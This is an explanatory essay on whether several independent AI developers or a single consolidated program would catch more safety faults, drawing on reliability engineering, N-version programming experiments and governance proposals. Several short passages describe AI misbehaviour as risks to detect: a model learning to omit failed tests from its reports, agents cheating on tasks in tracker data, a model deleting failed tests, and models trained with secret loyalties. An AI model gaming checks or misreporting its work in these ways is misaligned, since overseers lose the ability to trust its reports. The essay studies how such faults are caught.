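# Several independent AI developers or one program: which catches more safety errors

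## The question and the two positions

A few organizations train the most capable AI systems, and each tests its own systems for faults that could make them unsafe. Some AI governance proposals would merge the developers of a country or a group of allied countries into a single project. Opponents argue that separate developers, with their own designs, training methods and ideas about safety, notice errors in each other's work that a single project would overlook in its own. Supporters respond that a single project could use more people and computing power to find faults and would be under less pressure to hurry.

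### One fault in two worlds

A fault from a small experiment can be followed through both arrangements. Developers often train a language model by letting it answer questions and rewarding the answers that a judge accepts, a method called reinforcement learning. Where no answer key exists, the judge is often another language model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used such a judge to teach Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. It rejected "Rome", for the Roman Republic, despite giving it a 96% chance of being correct, because it was set to accept only answers above 98%.

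After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it could still name 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. Its accuracy and overall refusal rate, which a developer would normally watch, looked about the same as those of models trained with an equally strict grader without this bias.

A mistake about the capital of Austria-Hungary is harmless, but a model could learn in the same way to leave failed tests out of its work reports. This could happen if a grader tends to mark down reports that mention such failures, and the model's score for finished work might even rise.

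The same fault could arise in a world with four developers, where developer A's grader has the bias and A's figures look normal. Developer B used a different grader, and when B's staff give both models the same failing job, B's model reports the failure and A's does not. The contrast is a clue, but it is useful only if B has access to A's model and a reason to test this behavior, B's own grader is free of the bias, B tells someone, and A acts on it.

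With only one program, the same grader may score every advanced model in the country, and the people who might catch the fault would be relying on figures that hide it. However, the program has the training records. Yue and Vance showed that the twelve verdicts were the cause by changing them by hand and training again. With a more lenient grader, refusals on new former-state capitals went from 5% to 90%. A second team inside the program could run the same test, but a rival that sees only the finished model could not.

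The four-developer world also loses much of its advantage if the graders are alike, and in this experiment they were. Yue and Vance compared judges from four labs. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges barely helped, since the two models that learned from it gave up 85% and 95% of the capitals. These were small models answering trivia, so the percentages are weak evidence about the graders inside the leading companies. But they show that judges from different labs can make the same errors.

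### Terms, and three claims that people run together

A *developer* is an organization that trains its own leading AI models, not a company that builds products on somebody else's model. A *consolidated program* is a single project, under one authority, that trains all the most advanced models in a country or bloc. Heavy regulation does not by itself create a consolidated program. If a government licenses four companies and each still trains its own models, there are four developers.

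A *blind spot* is a safety fault that a developer's own methods tend to miss, like the missing admissions at Developer A. A *safety theory* is a developer's account of what could go wrong with its systems and why its methods prevent it. An example would be the theory that dangerous behavior comes from sloppy grading and that better graders will remove it. Two developers that share no code or data can still hold the same theory, and then neither will look very hard for faults that the theory rules out. A *cross-check* is a test of one developer's system, method or claim by another developer or a body independent of the one being tested.

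The case for having several developers usually mixes three claims.

- The *detection claim* is that a rival can find your fault. It needs cross-checks, and it needs the rival's blind spots to differ from yours.
- The *search claim* is that several research efforts make it likelier that at least one of them finds a way to build safe systems. Nobody has to look at anybody else's model for this to hold.
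- The *containment claim* is that well-behaved AI systems elsewhere can hold back a bad one. It comes into play only after the fault has got past everyone, and it turns on whether defense can keep up with attack.

The present state of the field gives the search claim some support. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also thinks better graders will help only for the next few generations of models. This is a good reason to want several approaches but a weaker reason to want several developers, because one program can fund more than one approach, and a method that works at one company protects nobody else until the others adopt it. The capitals experiment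 illustrates the value of changing approach on a small scale. Adding more judges failed, but changing the method mostly worked. When Yue and Vance dropped the judge and rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers, it kept about nine in ten of the capitals.

One of these claims can easily be true without the others. The search claim would hold for four secretive companies with very different research programs, but having all four would not improve detection. Companies with nearly identical models might balance each other's strength and still all miss the same faults.

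### Bengio's network of independent labs

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023), who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes a network of labs in many democracies to develop defensive AI systems. The network is a fallback, because he expects regulation to fail sometimes. Some country will have weak rules, or some company or army will skimp on safety, and a "rogue AI" will appear, meaning a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. Governments would provide most of the money, but the labs would be nonprofit and nongovernmental. An umbrella organization would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing resources.

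In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. Bengio uses the phrase for several situations. In one, a lab gets far ahead of the rest and its AI goes rogue, with nothing equally strong to counter it. In another, all the labs answer to one powerful authority, and that authority goes wrong. In a third, a commercial lab makes an important discovery and keeps it from the others. He similarly worries that if a single democracy controls the most advanced systems and then stops being a democracy, everyone is at risk.

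This explains why he insists on both independence and sharing. Independence guards against the strong-handed authority and keeps out commercial and military aims, which he thinks would start an arms race and make safety a lower priority. Sharing guards against the runaway leader, because if the labs have been passing their progress to each other, a rogue AI from one lab will meet several good ones that are at least as capable. Bengio adds that research does best when groups pursue different approaches and exchange results. He does not want open publication, though, since attackers or a rogue AI could read it and design around the defenses. Bengio's *NAIAC written statement* (2023), prepared for a US advisory committee on AI, describes classified research that circulates only inside the network.

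Most of this argument rests on the search and containment claims. In the post that announced the article, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio wrote that the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure and excessive concentration of power, and on strong governance with an international and democratic mandate. Labs that share their work could also inspect it, but he does not base his case on that. He also does not address the tension between the benefits and risks of sharing. As the labs share more methods and results, their systems become more evenly matched, which helps containment, but also more alike, so a mistake in a shared method appears in every lab at once.

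Bengio's proposed network lies somewhere between separate companies and one program. The proposal doesn't defend today's market, since he expects for-profit labs to withhold discoveries and sacrifice some safety for revenue.

### The case for one program

The first argument for a single program is about resources. Four developers each hire their own safety researchers, build their own tests and use their own computing power to run them. A merged program could do the common work once and move the freed staff to problems that no single company now has the resources to study. It could also give every checker access to every training record, which competitors have obvious reasons not to share.

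A developer that delays a release to look for faults may also lose ground to one that does not. Merging the American developers into one would remove this pressure at home, but not the pressure from foreign rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Supporters of one program also want fewer risky attempts. Each more powerful system has some chance of being dangerous in a way its makers missed. If one such system could do damage that no number of good systems could undo, it makes sense to build few of them and inspect each one closely. Four developers who decide separately will build more than one developer would. The argument depends on the containment claim being false. It also leaves out that one developer may change what all the others do by demonstrating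 a working safety method or producing hard evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous.

The essay *ai centralization and the one ring* deliberately sets out only the worries about centralization, but even it accepts part of this case. It grants that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards, and that a single project may therefore be the best option available.

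### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider both sides in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match people across most kinds of mental work. They ask how merging the West's AGI projects into one would affect racing, the concentration of power, and the security of the models against theft. They call the piece a rough research note, and their firmest conclusion is that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad.

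Their best guess is that a single project would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor and closer ties to the US government, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. They doubt that the safety gains would outweigh these harms, partly because they expect China to speed up in response. Checks and balances could help, but a single project could remove them more easily than it could remove a competitor.

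Fault-finding is a small part of Forethought's argument. Forethought observes that competitors have an incentive to scrutinize each other's systems, and that a merger would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. It worries in particular about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to secretly serve a particular person or group. These points don't settle how many ordinary safety errors each arrangement would catch. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, below 10%, and acknowledges that many others put it higher. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept the whole argument about power and still prefer whichever arrangement misses fewer faults. Forethought itself thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference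 between one project and several.

### The developers in December 2026

The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also trains its own large models, as do Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot.

Their models already differ visibly on at least one kind of fault. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an independent security startup, is a cross-check in the sense above. One of its measures is how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8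 Flash. The gap between the two Google models is larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and either the OpenAI or the Anthropic model, so the number of companies is a crude measure of how much their models differ. According to the same report, most public data on model safety still come from the developers' own evaluations.

No consolidated program exists to compare with the separate developers. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for state ownership, and *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes it. Policy in Washington assumes separate firms. In June, President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026), but the government could hold stakes without merging the companies. The three main AI bills before Congress would have a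 new regulator evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The White House has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Nobody can count the faults a consolidated program missed and compare the total with the separate companies' record. The evidence has to come from narrower sources: experiments on software and AI models, tests developers have run on each other, and older projects in nuclear weapons and physics.

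## How much a second check is worth

The case for a second checker is older than AI. The political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 paper, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the airliner to make up for a rudder problem. Landau thought government should have backups too. He was arguing against administrators who wanted no two offices to do the same job, which works only if every office is perfectly reliable.

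Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had shown that a machine with enough duplicate parts can be more reliable than any of those parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau's claim that adding duplicates one by one makes reliability grow geometrically. If AI developers each miss 20% of safety faults, two together would miss 4%, three would miss 0.8% and four would miss 0.16%.

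Duplicates also provide a comparison. According to the blog Acquisition Talk, the Pentagon was paying an average of over $400 million per rocket launch and couldn't know this was too much until SpaceX could do it for under $100 million. The blog's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints a passage in which Landau makes the general point that in an organization with the bare minimum of parts, "error could not be detected".

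The fall from 20% to 4% to 0.8% happens only if a fault that gets past one developer is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next.

### Two developers and a hundred faults

Suppose developer A's system has 100 safety faults and A misses 20 of them. Developer B, which also misses 20% of faults, then tests the same system. If their errors are unrelated, B catches 80% of the faults A missed, leaving four undetected.

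But those 20 faults are not a random sample. Some may be hard for anyone to find, such as behavior that appears only after days of work. Both developers may miss others because they use the same kind of grader.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive a formula that includes this overlap. Give each fault a score of 1 if a developer misses it and 0 if not. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the error correlation. The covariance of the scores, which measures how far they move together, is the joint miss rate minus p₁ · p₂. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

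joint miss rate = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁ · p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The other term is the extra overlap that arises because the two checks tend to err on the same cases. Multiplying by the square root converts the correlation, which has no units, into a share of faults.

If checks A and B each miss 20% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss the same error 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%, of the time. B then catches only 48% of the errors A missed.

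When both developers have the same miss rate p, the share of A's misses that B catches simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.4, B catches at most 60% of A's misses, however good the two developers are. In relative terms, correlation increases the number of faults that escape both developers most when both are careful. If each misses 1% of faults, one fault in 10,000 escapes both when their errors are uncorrelated, but about 41 in 10,000 escape at a correlation of 0.4. A safety argument that multiplies two small miss rates to get a tiny one therefore deserves the most suspicion.

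Two checkers together can't miss more errors than the better one misses alone. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their errors are unrelated and 5% if the weaker one repeats every error of the stronger. In the second case, the correlation between their errors is about 0.69, the highest possible for this pair, and the weaker checker adds nothing. The joint miss rate can therefore vary tenfold without any change in either checker's own error rate.

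A more different checker may also make more errors, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, so the most different checker is not always the best choice. Suppose A can choose between B and another developer, C. C's methods are so unlike A's that the correlation is only 0.1, but C misses half of all faults. A and C together miss 12% of faults, more than the 10.4% that A and B miss together.

All of this assumes that B tests A's system and that A repairs what B finds. If B tests only half of A's systems, 15.2% of faults go undetected on average. A consolidated program would match the full cross-check if it reduced its miss rate to 10.4%.

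Adding a second checker may also change the miss rates. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding redundancy to a system that relies on people can make it less reliable, because each person leaves work to the others. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the benefit of having two developers disappears if each relaxes until it misses about a third of faults. With unrelated errors, each would have to miss about 45%. This possibility is theoretical and isn't evidence of how AI developers respond to being checked, but the formula alone can't rule it out.

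### Errors with a common cause

How much a third or fourth developer would add depends on why developers make the same errors, so the correlation between two developers' errors is not enough to determine it.

Reliability engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear plants. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* give the example of two pressure sensors. Each can break on its own, but both stop working if solids clog the tap that connects them to the system. The usual model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, divides each unit's failures into those with an independent cause and those with a shared cause. The fraction with a shared cause is called the *beta factor*, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit at once.

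If each developer misses 20% of faults and the beta factor is 30%, then 6% of all faults get past every developer for the same reason. Adding developers can reduce only the other 14 percentage points. The table compares this case with one where errors are unrelated and one where faults vary in difficulty but none is impossible to find. The figures for varying difficulty come from a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, with a correlation of 0.4 between any two developers' errors.

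| Developers checking | All miss it: unrelated errors | All miss it: 30% of misses have a shared cause | All miss it: varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With a shared cause, a third developer brings the rate close to its floor of 6%, and a fourth adds almost nothing. With varying difficulty, two developers do worse than in the shared-cause case but eight do much better. An experiment that measures only the correlation between pairs can't distinguish these cases, although they have very different implications for how many developers are worth having.

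The 30% is an illustration, not an estimate for AI developers, and it would be a bad score for industrial equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist that assigns a beta factor of 30% to equipment with the worst mark on every item, including separation, similarity, procedures and training. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives sensors between 1% and 10%. These checklists rely on expert judgment, and their slides include the criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

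Changing how the units combine their signals doesn't remove the failures they share. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a system in which either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown with one that needs signals from two out of three. Independent failures contribute three times as much in the two-out-of-three system, but shared failures contribute the same amount in both.

Engineers can reduce it in two ways. They can make the root cause rarer, for example by keeping solids out of the tap, or they can remove the *coupling factor*, Rausand and Lundteigen's term for what the units have in common, by giving each sensor its own tap. Using different designs and different software serves the same purpose. In AI, a biased grader would be a root cause, and its use by several developers would be a coupling factor. A consolidated program could work on the root cause just as effectively as separate developers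 could, and removing a root cause also prevents errors that developers don't share.

A shared cause often does not disable everything. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 405 common-cause events in a US nuclear regulator's database from 1997 to 2020, of which only 69 count as complete failures. The number of events also fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, so the floor in such a model need not be fixed.

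In Ma and colleagues' baseline estimates, failures that begin with a design, manufacturing or installation error are 40–80% more likely than average to be shared, and those that begin in the environment are two to three times as likely. Failures inside a single component, such as wear, are about half as likely as average to be shared. A flawed training method looks more like a design error than like wear, which suggests that developers who use the same method will share its faults. This is only an analogy, since the data are about pumps, valves and generators.

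To allow for partial failures, engineers estimate separately how often a cause disables two units, three units and so on. Harden (2017) did this for communication lines on a spacecraft in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, a set of slides prepared for NASA. He assumed that one line fails 1 time in 1,000 and used rates of shared failure from nuclear plants. With two lines, both fail about 1 time in 14,300, compared with 1 in a million if the failures were unrelated. With eight lines, all of them fail 1 time in 233,200.

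Harden concludes that lines beyond the fourth add little, since the second line already prevents 93% of the original failures and the next six together prevent less than 7%. But each of those six still removes between 23% and 45% of the failures left by the lines before it. His conclusion is sensible if a remaining failure would only be expensive, but if it could be catastrophic, even a small reduction might justify adding another line.

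### Counting votes and counting alarms

Another common measure is the effective number of checkers. Averaging n independent readings divides their variance, or random scatter, by n. If every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the scatter shrinks less, and the average is only as good as one taken over this many independent readings:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.4, two checkers are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and four are worth about 1.8. Adding more never raises the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Kish (1965) and uses it to estimate that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

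This is the right measure when people combine opinions by averaging or voting. It would suit a panel asked whether a new system is safe enough to release, if no single test could settle the matter. But when developers are searching for a particular fault, one success is enough if others can verify it. If eight developers find nothing wrong with a model and a ninth produces logs of the model deleting failed tests, the logs settle the question even though the other eight found nothing.

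Treating the effective number as a count of alarms therefore gives wrong answers. For developers that each miss 20% of faults, 2.5 independent alarms would imply that at least 1.8% of faults always escape. At the same correlation of 0.4, the actual minimum is about 9% if a single shared cause explains the whole correlation, and there is no minimum above zero if faults only vary in difficulty. A low effective number is evidence that checkers err together, which is bad for both purposes, but it doesn't show how many faults all of them would miss.

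### The cost of false alarms

If one alarm is enough to stop a release, every added checker also adds false alarms. Suppose three developers each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. If these errors are unrelated, at least one developer raises a false alarm on about 14% of sound systems (1 − 0.95³). Similarity between checkers helps here, because checkers that always raised their false alarms together would stop only 5% of sound systems.

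The AI judges in the capitals experiment made errors of this kind, and letting any one of them reject an answer would have been at least as bad as the majority vote.

Landau's airliner has its spare parts in *parallel*, so it stays in the air as long as one of them works. Parts in *series* must all work, so a process of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Likewise, three offices reviewing a rocket launch are in parallel if one approval is enough and in series if all three must approve.

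However, an agency can err either by launching a faulty rocket or by grounding a sound one. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Putting the offices in series makes the agency less likely to launch a faulty rocket but more likely to ground a sound one, and putting them in parallel has the opposite effect.

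The same trade-off appears when three developers with unrelated errors, each with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, review a new AI system:

| Objections needed to stop a release | Faults missed | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If all three must object, the group misses more than twice as many faults as one developer working alone. No rule minimizes both kinds of error, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay a good one. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* (1997) examines agencies that face this choice under political pressure. Politicians tell the US Food and Drug Administration not to hold up important new drugs, but also expect it to prevent any major accident. Heimann studied in particular how the agency handled AIDS therapies, where a delay could also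 lead to deaths.

False alarms are a bigger problem when serious faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault. A single developer would flag eight of the ten, along with about 50 sound systems, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real. If one objection from any of three developers were enough to flag a system, they would flag nearly all ten, but also about 141 sound systems, so only one alarm in 15 would be real. People who see that many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

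An alarm could trigger a closer look instead of stopping the release. This takes little work when the developer that raised the alarm can give others an example to reproduce. But if A does the checking and may dismiss any finding that its own methods don't confirm, B's alarm will be least effective on the faults those methods miss.

Separate developers by default have a weaker check than any of the three rules in the table. Each developer decides on its own releases, so it can go ahead even if all its rivals object, unless a regulator, a contract or public pressure gives their objections some force.

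## What happened when separate teams wrote the same software

In the 1980s, software engineers ran experiments on *N-version programming* to find out how often separate teams make the same mistakes. In this method, N teams each write a program from the same specification without contacting each other. All the programs then run on the same inputs, and the system acts on the answer that most of them give.

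In 1978, Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his colleague L. Chen proposed having separate teams write the same software. Engineers already protected hardware with spare copies, but a copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. Programs written by different people might contain different mistakes. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

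Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" about the method was that two versions written separately would be unlikely to contain similar errors. He hoped to save money by skipping some of the usual testing of each program, while the group as a whole would still be very reliable. Someone suggested buying the programs by mail from hobbyists.

Some systems compared the programs' outputs instead of taking a vote. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. This is closer than voting to a cross-check between AI developers, because a difference is a warning even if nobody yet knows which program is right. Comparing outputs gives no warning when both programs are wrong in the same way.

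### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

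The students were graduates or advanced undergraduates, and most had worked as programmers for less than a year. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson were able to remove ambiguities from the specification beforehand.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, since a common set might have removed mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had checked heavily. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

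Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

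and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates from the experiment, this gives about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software engineering. The actual number was ten times as high. Knight and Leveson calculated that this was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance can't explain it.

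Sharing a classroom doesn't explain the common failures either. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The expected number of shared failures by chance was less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. Some of the faults unique to one program were simple slips, such as forgetting to set a value. The shared ones were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

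The number of shared mistakes poorly predicts the number of joint failures. The cosine mistake made the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two AI companies could likewise miss the same dangerous behavior for quite different reasons, and comparing their methods might not reveal this.

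Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests catch mostly random slips, so a disproportionate share of the remaining faults are ones that many people make. If so, a rival testing a finished AI model would face a harder set of faults than the developer started with, and judging the rival by its miss rate across all faults would overstate how much it could add.

### The dispute with the method's defenders

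Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming rather than N-version programming, which needs strict rules for development and communication. They also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few and a six-page specification left too little room for different designs. They pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams used six programming languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical across two programs.

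In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and the UCLA group had published no better failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own work. Knight and Leveson's specification was short because it left out the algorithms. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of them, which gave its teams less freedom to differ.

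Their most important reply was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, not joint failures, and had never tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested for it with 20 programs from four universities, using a development process close to UCLA's. The group also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process produces fewer joint failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that an N-version system gives a wrong answer only if several programs make similar errors at once. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true for a missile defense system or an aircraft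 in flight, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model can usually wait while people investigate a disagreement.

### Why teams that never speak fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), the NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee had already explained why separating the teams might not be enough. Their model starts with all the programmers who might have written a program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose programs would fail on x, which measures how hard the input is.

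If two programmers from this population work separately, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it replaces the correlation term in the earlier formula for the joint miss rate. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would by chance, even though neither programmer has influenced the other.

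Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the condition favors tails.

The effect can be much larger when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and the rest each cause between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. An average program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

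Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a majority vote would need. They assumed that no input would make more than 10% of programs fail and that an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it would take 17. And if more than half of all programs would fail on some inputs, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer on those inputs more likely. AI developers who share a mistaken safety theory could have the same problem if they settled a question by majority vote.

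### Teams with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is likely to be hard for the next. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They let each team use its own method, with its own pattern of difficulty. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, then

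chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) · (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve timing. Teams that use method A fail on 30% of the geometry inputs and 10% of the timing inputs, and teams that use method B do the reverse. Every team fails on 20% of inputs overall. Two teams that both use method A fail together on 5% of inputs. A team that uses A and a team that uses B fail together on only 3%, which is less than the 4% expected if their failures were independent.

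This is the best theoretical argument for having developers with different approaches, but the evidence that it happens in practice is weak. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and a negative one in another experiment, though that case was rather contrived. Variety can help even if the correlation isn't negative. If the methods are equally reliable and one success is enough, a pair of teams with different methods will on average fail together less often than a pair with the same method. Under a two-out-of-three vote, mixing methods can make failure more likely.

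Choosing methods with opposite weaknesses requires knowing what those weaknesses are, and Littlewood and colleagues note that developers seldom do. A single authority that knew them could assign methods deliberately, as Airbus did to some extent for the A320's flight controls. Competing AI companies choose methods that suit themselves, so their weaknesses might complement each other only by luck.

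### Three ordinary programs or one good one

In 1997 the software researcher Les Hatton argued in the magazine *IEEE Software* that a customer who could pay for three programs of ordinary quality would get a more reliable result by having them vote than by spending the same money on a single state-of-the-art program. He accepted that the three programs would not fail independently. He also thought the advantage of voting would grow as customers demanded higher reliability.

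Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked his argument against the results of the Knight–Leveson experiment. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three programs, using a two-out-of-three vote, failed on about 37. A single program would therefore have to be 19 times as reliable as the average one to match the group.

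Eight of the 27 programs did better than that. But their owner would have struggled to identify them, because all 27 had passed their acceptance tests. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 passes 200 random tests about 82% of the time. To be 99% sure that a program fails on fewer than one input in 10,000, a tester needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. Voting therefore helps partly by protecting against the choice of a bad program. The worst program caused half of all the failures in the experiment, and without it the factor falls from 19 to 11.

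Hatton's claim about rising quality is less well supported. Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one by one to imitate a better development process. The factor fell at first, but once they had removed nine or more programs it ranged from 25 to 92, as Hatton would expect. The NASA data showed the opposite. Voting reduced failures two- to fivefold under the three test conditions where single programs failed least often, and 12- and 64-fold under the two where they failed most often. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance which pattern a new project will follow. This matters for AI because the leading developers already test their models heavily before anyone else sees them.

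Putting all the money into one program also brings diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults first. In a large set of problem reports on IBM systems, a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. A different program might not contain the same rare faults.

Keeping teams apart adds salaries, and it can also make some errors harder to catch. Boeing decided against separate software teams for its 777 because the rules of separation would have limited conversation between software engineers and system engineers. Those conversations catch errors in the requirements that every team would otherwise copy into its software. AI companies that guard their methods from each other lose similar conversations, which a consolidated program could keep.

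### The same specification, forty years later

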